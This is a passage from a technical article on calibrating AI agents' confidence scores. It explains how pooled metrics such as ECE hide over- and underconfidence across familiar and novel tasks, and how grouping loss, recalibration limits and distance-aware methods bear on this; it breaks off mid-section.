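# Calibration of an agent's confidence in familiar and novel situations, and why one overall score misleads

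## What calibration means for an agent that meets both familiar and novel situations

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its rate of success. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages. If a calibrated agent gives each of a hundred tasks an 80% chance of success, about eighty should succeed.

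A coding agent at a software company may spend weeks on the same few kinds of bug and then be asked to change a payment system in a programming language it has hardly met. In both cases, its confidence score, the number between 0 and 1 that it gives as its probability of success, helps determine what it does next. The agent proceeds if the score is high, but if the score is low it can ask the user a question or abstain, which means declining the task or passing it to a person. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, treats this as a choice the agent faces at every step of a long task. The right response to a low score also depends on its cause. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the agent should ask the user if the request is ambiguous, but search or hand over the task if a fact is missing, and that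 a single number doesn't show which problem it has.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with an engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an authentication error. A language model estimates the chance of success at 72% before any code is written, 78% midway through the work, and 92% after reviewing the finished patch. A final reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails. A single patch can fail even if the 92% estimate was well calibrated, since about one in twelve tasks given that estimate should fail, so judging calibration requires many tasks.

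Language models also act on their confidence when no engineer has set a cut-off for them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they declined in the second, consistent with comparing confidence to a threshold. The researchers then altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Shifting them in the direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the opposite way made it abstain more. Errors in a model's confidence can therefore lead it to act wrongly.

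### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token, so the probability it gave to its own answer can serve as a confidence score. Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with commercial systems that return only text. A third is to run the model several times and use the share of runs that agree. This takes more compute, and agreement is hard to define for actions because two different database queries may return the same result.

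The score can also come from a separately trained predictor. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, record a coding model's internal activations when it chooses an action, and fit a simple statistical model that uses them to predict whether the task will succeed.

Researchers disagree about which confidence signal is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one comparison in which stated percentages did better than probabilities estimated by sampling, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which agreement among answers did better than stated confidence. It also found that the best signal can change with how one measures, even when the answers stay the same.

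An agent's confidence could refer to the chance that its next action is right or the chance that the whole run (one complete attempt at the task, made of many steps) reaches its goal. Hathidara argues for the whole run, because several actions may be acceptable at any step and only the final outcome can be clearly labeled a success or failure. Below, "success" means that an agent's run reaches its goal or, for a single question, that the answer is correct.

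### Measuring calibration

The formal definition is short. A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value p that the system uses,

P(success | confidence = p) = p.

The left-hand side is the share of successes among all cases that received the score p. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of cases, not of a single forecast, and it depends on which collection is used. An unchanged agent that was calibrated on last year's tasks may be miscalibrated on this year's because the mix of tasks is different.

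A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping cases with similar confidence and plotting each group's success rate against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues drew these curves for three leading models of early 2026 on 100 difficult software tasks, and every curve lay well below the diagonal. When Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were near 100%, the success rate was roughly 20%.

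The simplest summary of calibration is the confidence gap, mean confidence minus success rate over a set of cases. The gap is positive when the agent is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. In the same experiment, reviewers of finished patches estimated an average 73% chance of success for GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks, a gap of 38 percentage points. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

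Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at each bin separately. It takes the absolute gap between mean confidence and success rate in every bin and averages these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |mean confidence in bin − success rate in bin|

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, and an evaluator sorts them into two bins, below and above 0.5.

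| Bin | Confidence scores | Mean confidence | Successes | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | +0.13 |

The lower bin contributes 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the upper bin 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.08, so the ECE is 0.16. Averaged over the tasks, a bin's mean confidence differs from its success rate by 16 percentage points. Yet the confidence gap over all ten tasks is zero, because the errors in the two bins offset each other and mean confidence and success rate are both 0.60. Merging the two bins would also reduce the ECE to zero. Lin and colleagues warn that ECE depends on the number of bins and how they are drawn, and that these choices can reverse the ranking of two methods. Small samples also distort ECE, and ten real tasks would be too few to draw conclusions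 from.

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in the example the two successes in the lower bin had confidences of 0.3 and 0.4, and the two failures in the upper bin had confidences of 0.7 and 0.8. The squared differences for all ten predictions then add up to 2.26, so the Brier score is 0.226.

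The main advantage of the Brier score is that it is strictly proper, which means an agent gets the lowest (best) expected score only by reporting the true probability of success. If that probability is q and the agent reports c, the expected squared difference between the report and the outcome is q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term comes from chance in the outcome and doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero only when c equals q. For a task with a true probability of 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.8 gives 0.46.

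AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The ten tasks contain six successes and four failures, which make 24 success-failure pairs. The success has higher confidence in 16 pairs and three are ties, so the AUROC is (16 + 1.5) ÷ 24, or 0.73.

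### Calibration without discrimination

If we replace all ten scores with 0.6, the average success rate, the forecast is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But it is useless for deciding which task to hand over, because every task has the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. The original scores carried more information, even though their ECE was 0.16. Their Brier score is slightly lower (better), at 0.226 compared with 0.24 for the constant forecast. A good Brier score requires confidence scores that are close to the success rates and differ between easy and hard cases.

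Near-constant forecasts occur in practice. Mammen and colleagues tested several confidence scores on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small coding model that solved 35.6% of 971 Python tasks. A score based on recalibrated token probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520. The predictor that used internal activations had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a better AUROC, 0.784. The token-probability score had a Brier score of 0.230, so it was about as useful as always forecasting the 35.6% average, which would have scored 0.229. The activation-based predictor had a Brier score of 0.179, so choosing between the two on ECE alone would have selected the worse one.

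Recalibration easily produces this result. Recalibrating means using past outcomes to learn a rule that converts old scores into better-calibrated ones, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.4. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated the scores from GPT-5.2 Codex's patch reviews and lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Their method, Platt scaling, shifts and compresses the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot improve discrimination. AUROC for those reviews was 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance. Recalibration removed the overconfidence on average, but the scores would still have given an engineer little help in deciding which patches to reject.

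Confidence scores can also rank outcomes well but be poorly calibrated. A system that gave 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure would have an AUROC of 1 and very poor calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a milder case in agents that can ask the user for clarification. All three of its methods gave confidence well above the success rate, yet the scores remained useful for ranking. Ranking is enough for someone choosing which ten patches out of a hundred to review, but a rule such as "proceed above 0.8" works only if the scores are calibrated.

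### Familiar and novel, easy and hard

A situation is familiar to an agent if it lies close to those on which its developers trained or tested it, and novel if it lies far from them, but there is no sharp border between the two. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show this with an image classifier that was right on 94% of its ordinary test pictures. As they brightened the pictures in three stages, accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38%, and any cutoff for calling the pictures novel would be arbitrary. With language models, even the distance is hard to measure because the training text is so large, though word frequency is a rough proxy. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, looked up the key words of their quiz topics in an open model's training text and found that 21% of the topics occurred fewer than 100,000 times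 among six trillion tokens.

Novelty is not the same as difficulty. A task is hard for an agent if the agent's chance of success is low, whatever the reason. Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, help separate the two. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that a shift of 13 is common on internet forums, where people use it to hide spoilers, while most other shifts are rare, and that how common a shift is has little to do with how much work it takes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), novelty alone made this simple task hard for GPT-4, which decoded at least half of the messages with the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but under 3% with any other shift.

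A novel task need not be hard. OpenAI's later model o1 scored 100% on a common version of an acronym task and 99.9% on a rare one, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), although it used far more tokens on the rare version. On ciphers, o1 still did better with the common shift when the hidden message was an improbable string of words.

Situations that are familiar but hard are just as common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined photographs that show several objects at once, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. These photographs come from the same source as the training data, so they are not novel, but more than one label may be correct, and the classifiers were much less certain about them. A coding agent faces the same kind of situation when a test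 fails intermittently in a program it has edited a hundred times.

How hard a question seems to people is a poor substitute for either measure. All 30 models that Mosolova and Seddah tested could give the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, in India, but only four could say what is on the heroine's pin in *The Hunger Games*. On topics where a model did badly overall, it did about equally badly on beginner and expert questions, whereas people in a pilot comparison did gradually worse as the questions got harder.

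An agent's confidence score should therefore fall when its chance of success falls, and novelty should lower the score only as far as it lowers that chance. Guérin and colleagues make the corresponding argument about monitors, the components that accept or reject a system's output. They argue that a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs will discard good results and let through mistakes on familiar inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor accepts correct predictions and rejects incorrect ones wherever the input comes from.

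Low confidence on novel tasks is therefore not a virtue in itself. If an agent gives 0.3 to a kind of novel task and succeeds at 90% of them, its confidence gap is −0.6, an error as large as giving 0.9 to tasks at which it succeeds 30% of the time. The consequences differ, since needless handovers waste people's time while unwarranted confidence lets bad work through, but both are failures of calibration. For an agent that meets both kinds of situation, the requirement is

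P(success | confidence = p, familiar) = p and P(success | confidence = p, novel) = p.

This definition is stricter than the one that pools all cases, because an agent can meet the pooled definition while being underconfident on familiar tasks and overconfident on novel ones.

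## How errors cancel in a single overall score

Suppose a coding agent assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 1,000 tasks. It succeeds at 675 of the 750 familiar tasks (90%) and 125 of the 250 novel ones (50%). Overall, it succeeds at 800 of the 1,000 tasks, or 80%, which matches its confidence. All the tasks fall into one bin, where mean confidence equals the success rate, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

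Yet 0.8 is wrong for both kinds of task. The agent is underconfident by 0.1 on familiar tasks and overconfident by 0.3 on novel ones. Weighted by group size, the average absolute gap is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. The pooled calculation keeps the signs, so the two gaps cancel, giving 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.

An ECE of zero is a global score, a single calibration figure computed over all cases pooled. A global score can mislead when overconfidence in some cases cancels underconfidence in others, as it does here. It can also mislead when a large group of cases dilutes the errors in a small one, or when the mix of tasks has changed since the test.

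### Opposite errors at the same score

ECE keeps errors in different bins from cancelling, as in the earlier example of ten tasks, but errors of opposite sign within the same bin still cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warned that this can push ECE close to zero and make it hard to tell whether a new method has improved calibration or only increased cancellation. Narrower bins help only if the overconfident and underconfident predictions have different scores, so they can't help with the coding agent, whose scores are all 0.8.

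Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, named this the cancellation effect. In their illustration, a model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to two groups of equal size and is right 50% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The ECE is zero, although the average gap within groups is 0.2. The exact balance is a simplification, but errors in opposite directions do occur in practice. For instance, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models overconfident on a set of logic questions and underconfident on SAT English.

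Splitting the cases by a further feature can raise the average absolute error or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it. To see why, let s be a score and z the value of the feature, such as "familiar" or "novel". Among cases with score s, the overall success rate is the weighted average of the groups' success rates, so the overall error is the weighted average of the groups' errors:

P(success | s) − s = Σ P(z | s) × [P(success | s, z) − s], summing over z.

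By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Therefore

|P(success | s) − s| ≤ Σ P(z | s) × |P(success | s, z) − s|.

Averaging over all scores gives the pooled calibration error on the left and the average error within groups on the right. For the coding agent, these are 0 and 0.15. The two sides are equal only if, at every score, no group is overconfident while another is underconfident. Xiong and colleagues proved the result for a feature that measures how close a case lies to other data, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) pointed out that it holds for any feature.

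A large pooled error therefore proves miscalibration, but a small one doesn't rule it out. The inequality also applies when tasks are split by a feature that has nothing to do with success. If an evaluator sorted the 1,000 tasks at random into 100 groups of ten, luck alone would give some groups nine successes and others six, and the average gap would be roughly 0.1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that finer grouping makes the estimates noisier because each bin has fewer cases. An increase in error after splitting is evidence of cancellation only if it is larger than a random split would produce.

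### A small group in a large pool

An overall score can also hide errors that don't cancel, if they affect few tasks. Suppose the agent's confidence is now 0.9 on familiar tasks, which matches its success rate, and still 0.8 on novel tasks, but only 20 of the 1,000 tasks are novel. If it succeeds at ten of those 20, it is still overconfident on them by 0.3. With 0.8 and 0.9 in separate bins, the ECE is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, which most evaluators would consider excellent.

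Averaging the gaps within groups doesn't help here. No group is underconfident, so no errors cancel, and this average is also 0.006. The evaluator has to report the novel tasks separately, and with only 20 of them the estimate will be rough.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes two different models that could both have an ECE of 0.05. One is moderately miscalibrated on all questions, and the other is well calibrated on most questions but has a small cluster of extremely confident wrong answers. An agent that reports a confidence of 1.0 on 1,000 tasks and fails at 50 has an ECE of 0.05 whether the failures are scattered at random or include every task that involves a database migration. In the second case, a user who asks for a migration is told it is certain to succeed, and it fails.

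Averages of other measures have the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated forecasts separately for three sources of biological data. One classifier still had a Brier score of 0.144 on the easiest source and 0.203 on the hardest, a difference that its average across the three did not show.

### The same agent on a different mix

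In every case in the table below, the coding agent reports 0.8 confidence on each task and succeeds at 90% of familiar tasks and 50% of novel ones. Only the numbers of familiar and novel tasks differ.

| Familiar tasks | Novel tasks | Success rate | Pooled confidence gap | Average absolute gap within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 750 | 250 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
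| 500 | 500 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 750 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.50 | +0.30 | 0.30 |

If n is the share of novel tasks, the pooled gap is 0.4n − 0.1, which is zero only when a quarter of the tasks are novel. The perfect ECE in the second row therefore depends on that mix as well as on the agent. The ECE also does not show the direction of the error. It is 0.10 both for familiar tasks alone, where the agent is underconfident, and for the even mix, where the agent is overconfident.

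A large commercial system shows the same effect. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied a model at Microsoft that estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. Other software then filters the advertisements, and those that remain enter an auction that uses the model's scores. In two regions, the same model had an ECE of 0.016 and 0.019 before filtering, but 0.078 and 0.081 among the advertisements that passed the filter. Nearly all of the increase arose because, among advertisements with similar scores, the filter tended to keep those that were less relevant than their scores implied.

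Somani and colleagues also showed that a calibrated score stays calibrated after such a selection if, among cases with the same score, selection is uncorrelated with the outcome. A filter that uses only the score meets this condition, but one that uses other information about the outcome generally doesn't. If a company gave the coding agent a random half of its usual tasks, the agent would remain calibrated. If the company instead wrote a script to handle most of the familiar tasks and gave the agent the rest, the agent would become overconfident overall, even though its score and chance of success on each remaining task wouldn't change.

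An evaluator who knows the future mix of tasks can reweight the test results to match it. To predict the fourth row of the table from the second, the evaluator counts each familiar task as one third of a task and each novel task as three, which gives the correct success rate of 0.6. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for outcomes. Its test sets contained equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so it weighted the cases to match the real-world proportion before drawing the reliability diagram. Reweighting by familiarity works only if the success rate within each group stays the same and the test includes tasks from every group. The first row has no novel tasks, so reweighting it can't show how the agent does on them.

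### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

ECE is zero for both the coding agent and an agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart, but the coding agent has a worse Brier score. With the original mix, each of its 800 successes contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of its 200 failures contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for a Brier score of 0.16. An agent that gave 0.9 to familiar tasks and 0.5 to novel ones would have a Brier score of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for the coding agent.

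However, someone who sees only the 0.16 can't tell whether a better score was possible. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) notes that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible forecasts of very unpredictable events or from poor forecasts of predictable ones. To tell which, we need a way to separate the agent's errors from the uncertainty in the tasks.

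Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, provide one. Let S be the confidence score of a case, C the success rate among all cases with that score, and Q the true chance of success given everything recorded about the case. Then

Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q).

The first term is the calibration loss, the distance between the scores and the success rates at those scores. The second is the grouping loss, the error that arises because cases with the same score have different true chances of success. The third is the irreducible loss, the randomness that would remain even if every score equalled the true chance. Kull and Flach proved the decomposition for all strictly proper scores. They add the squared errors for success and for failure, which doubles every figure. The version above, for a single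 probability, follows *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026).

The proof starts from the identity S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Q) + (Q − Y), where S is the score and Y is the outcome. Squaring the right side produces the three squared terms and cross products. The cross products average to zero because C is the mean of Q among cases with the same score, and Q is the mean outcome among cases with the same recorded features. The average of (Q − Y)² is Q(1 − Q), the variance of an event with probability Q.

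If familiarity is the only recorded feature that affects success, the coding agent's figures are as follows.

- Calibration loss: (0.8 − 0.8)² = 0
- Grouping loss: 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.9)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.0075 + 0.0225 = 0.03
- Irreducible loss: 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0675 + 0.0625 = 0.13

They add up to 0.16, the Brier score calculated directly. All of the agent's avoidable error is grouping loss, which a reliability diagram doesn't show. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true chances among cases with the same confidence score, averaged over those scores. It can remain even when calibration loss is zero, an observation that *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) traces to Murphy and Winkler in 1977.

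How much of the loss counts as irreducible depends on what the evaluator has recorded, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress. Suppose the 250 novel tasks involve two programming languages, and the agent succeeds at all 125 tasks in one and fails at all 125 in the other. Once the evaluator records the language, the irreducible loss falls from 0.13 to 0.0675 and the grouping loss rises from 0.03 to 0.0925. The Brier score is still 0.16, but much more of it is now avoidable. Grouping loss is also harder to estimate than calibration loss, because the true chances of success can never be observed directly.

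### Why recalibration cannot separate equal scores

Engineers usually respond to miscalibration by recalibrating the scores. Temperature scaling, one of the most common methods, converts a score s to log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

g(s) = σ(log(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ T), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the cases by score and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. If a score has a lower success rate than the next lower score, the method merges the two and gives both their joint average.

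Both methods use only the score, so a familiar task and a novel task that both start at 0.8 must get the same corrected score. With the original mix, replacing 0.8 with v would give a Brier score of 0.16 + (v − 0.8)², which is lowest at v = 0.8, so the best correction leaves the scores unchanged. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, in general, a correction based on the score alone can reduce calibration loss but not grouping loss.

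With 250 familiar and 750 novel tasks, recalibrating with a temperature of about 3.4 reduces the agent's confidence from 0.8 to 0.6. This eliminates the pooled error and lowers the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24. But the agent is now underconfident by 0.3 on familiar tasks and overconfident by 0.1 on novel ones, and the grouping loss stays at 0.03.

Experiments on real models show the same pattern. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors tested image classifiers on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual depictions of familiar objects. After isotonic regression, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region of its inputs and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the problem is worse on unfamiliar data. *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate predictor of whether a language model's answers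 are correct and tests it on subject areas left out of its training. Recalibrating with about 100 labeled answers from the new area restored the pooled calibration, but not the discrimination that the predictor had lost. In the study of biological forecasts, rescaling changed resolution, a measure of how far success rates differ between high and low scores, by at most 0.004.

A correction can also do harm when it is applied to a different mix. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, examined language models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct, across eight domains from mathematics to summarization. When they fitted a Platt scaling correction in one domain and applied it in another, the harm rate was 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labeled answers from the new domain. Even a correction fitted to the right mix, however,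 adjusts equal scores in the same way.

A correction needs information besides the score to tell the coding agent's familiar tasks from its novel ones. Given a score of 0.8, a rule that also used the task's label could return 0.5 for "novel" and 0.9 for "familiar", which would remove the entire grouping loss of 0.03. Otherwise the agent itself has to produce more informative scores, and *Calibrating sufficiently* cites earlier advice to train a new model for this purpose.

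### When average calibration is enough

Errors that cancel don't matter to a user whose tasks resemble the test and who only needs to predict the total number of failures. If a quarter of next month's 1,000 tasks will be novel, a manager who plans for 200 failures will be about right, and knowing which tasks are novel wouldn't change the total. Overall calibration also helps with individual decisions to some extent. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that, among all rules that use only the confidence score, comparing the calibrated score with the right cutoff gives the best results on average.

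Whether the grouping loss affects a decision depends on that cutoff. If a task is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above 40%, the agent should attempt both the familiar tasks at 90% and the novel ones at 50%, and the shared score of 0.8 leads to the right choice each time. If the cutoff is 70%, an agent relying on the shared score attempts 250 novel tasks that it should hand over. A user who knows which tasks are novel could do better than any rule based on the score alone.

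Medical statistics has a similar guarantee with a similar limit. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains that treating patients according to a calibrated risk score is, in expectation, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. This holds only for the patients as a whole, and the score can do worse than one of those policies within a subgroup. In the coding example with a 70% cutoff, never attempting novel tasks would be better than using the score to decide whether to attempt them.

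The objection also assumes that users face the average mix of tasks, and many don't. The 1,000 tasks might come equally from four teams, three of which maintain old software while the fourth works only in a new language. The pooled success rate is 80%, but three teams see 90% and the fourth sees 50%. The same can happen to one team that spends nine months on routine repairs and then three on a migration. Over the year, the agent's average confidence matches its success rate, but during the migration it is overconfident by 0.3 on every task.

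Every calibration measure averages over something, and getting every individual chance right is out of reach. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) rank definitions of calibration from the weakest, which requires only that average predicted risk match the overall event rate, to a "strong" form that they say occurs only in utopia. Between these extremes, cases can be grouped in many ways. The useful groupings separate cases whose chances of success differ, using a feature that the agent or its user can recognize before acting.

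## What happens to confidence far from the training data

Distance from the training data is one feature that can help predict how likely an agent is to succeed at a task before anyone attempts it. Success usually falls as the distance grows, but confidence may not fall with it. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can control how unusual an image is. Some networks provably become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the data. In many experiments, however, networks' predictions move toward a constant, cautious answer.

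### Why confidence can grow without limit

An image classifier computes a score f for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class k) = e^(f_k) ÷ Σ e^(f_r), summing over all classes r.

Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it depends only on the differences between scores. Many networks compute the scores with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

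Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each score follows a straight line,

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With two classes, a lead of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90, a lead of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a lead of 6.9 gives 0.999. Confidence approaches 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same v in the region. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing every score by the same number only makes the lead grow more slowly.

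The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They had to multiply random noise by a median factor of 8.1 before the network was 99.9% confident, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

The network's confidence fell on unfamiliar photographs, but far too little. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on ordinary test photographs, and it classified 91% of them correctly. On photographs of house numbers, its mean confidence was 0.80, but every answer was wrong because house numbers belong to none of the ten classes. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy therefore rose from 0.04 to 0.80.

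Hein and colleagues then added noise images to the training data and penalized high confidence on them and on slightly altered versions of them. Mean confidence dropped to 0.10 on new noise images, which is what an even split across ten classes gives, and to 0.26 on images of house numbers. But it stayed at 0.76 on photographs of other animals and objects, which look much more like the training data.

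### Drift toward a default answer

Falling confidence on unusual images is part of a wider pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across eight datasets of images and text, networks' outputs moved toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that answer is a probability of 10% for each class.

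One proposed explanation is that inputs unlike the training data produce weaker signals inside a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond mainly to patterns common in the training data, so the signal from an input without those patterns shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The biases then determine most of the output, and on their own they produce roughly the answer that would work best if the network had to give the same one for every input.

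This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because Hein and colleagues made inputs ever larger, while Kang and colleagues changed their content, for example by adding noise or replacing photographs with sketches. The drift has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network, and Kang and colleagues could not yet predict when it occurs or how far it goes. On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence had fallen only from 0.95 to 0.80, still far from 0.10.

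When a system falls back on its default, its behavior depends on what it learned to predict. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. A network trained to predict each action's reward therefore drifts toward predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and it did abstain more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the class, never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

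A language model's default response to unfamiliar questions depends on fine-tuning, the additional training on example responses that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) traced this default to the fine-tuning examples whose facts the model didn't already know. The model has trouble learning the right answer to each of the questions in these examples, but it can learn what kind of response usually follows them.

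In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on trivia questions. When every training example came with its correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labeled "I don't know" instead, the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. Attaching the same number of "I don't know" labels to random examples didn't help, because the model's responses then didn't vary with familiarity.

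Rewards had the same effect. On questions with four options, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0. However, Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar when the original model did badly on it, so their experiments can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

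### Making confidence depend on distance

An ordinary classifier's confidence reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between classes. It doesn't reflect how far the input lies from the training data, so an input can be remote from all the data and still get high confidence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, asked which forecast has the lowest Brier score in the worst case, if nothing is known about unfamiliar inputs. The answer is

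forecast = P(familiar) × model's forecast + P(unfamiliar) × even split across classes.

If a model with ten classes gives its top class 0.95, but the input has only a 40% chance of being familiar, the forecast for that class should be 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. The network averages its prediction over scores drawn with that variance, which pulls the probabilities toward an even split.

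This layer measures distances between the network's internal representations, so it fails if earlier layers give very different inputs the same representation. SNGP therefore limits the size of the weights in those layers, which keeps internal distances within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of the method, presents it as a practical baseline, not as the most exact Gaussian process available.

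SNGP lowered ECE only from 0.023 to 0.018 on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but from 0.153 to 0.090 on corrupted versions of them. Either of SNGP's two changes to the network alone left ECE on the corrupted images slightly higher than in the original network. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks did about as well as SNGP on these images, with an ECE of 0.087, but took six times as long per image. In a system that sorts chatbot requests by topic, SNGP raised the AUROC for recognizing requests outside the topics it knew from 0.90 to 0.97.

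Lowering an agent's confidence as tasks get farther from its training data guards against the worst case, but it can go too far when skills carry over, as a coding agent's may to a new programming language. Deciding how much to lower a confidence score requires results from tasks at a similar distance from the training data.

### Sparse regions of familiar data

Xiong and colleagues, who named the cancellation effect, combined distance with results. They defined the proximity of an image as

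proximity = e^(−average distance to its ten nearest neighbors).

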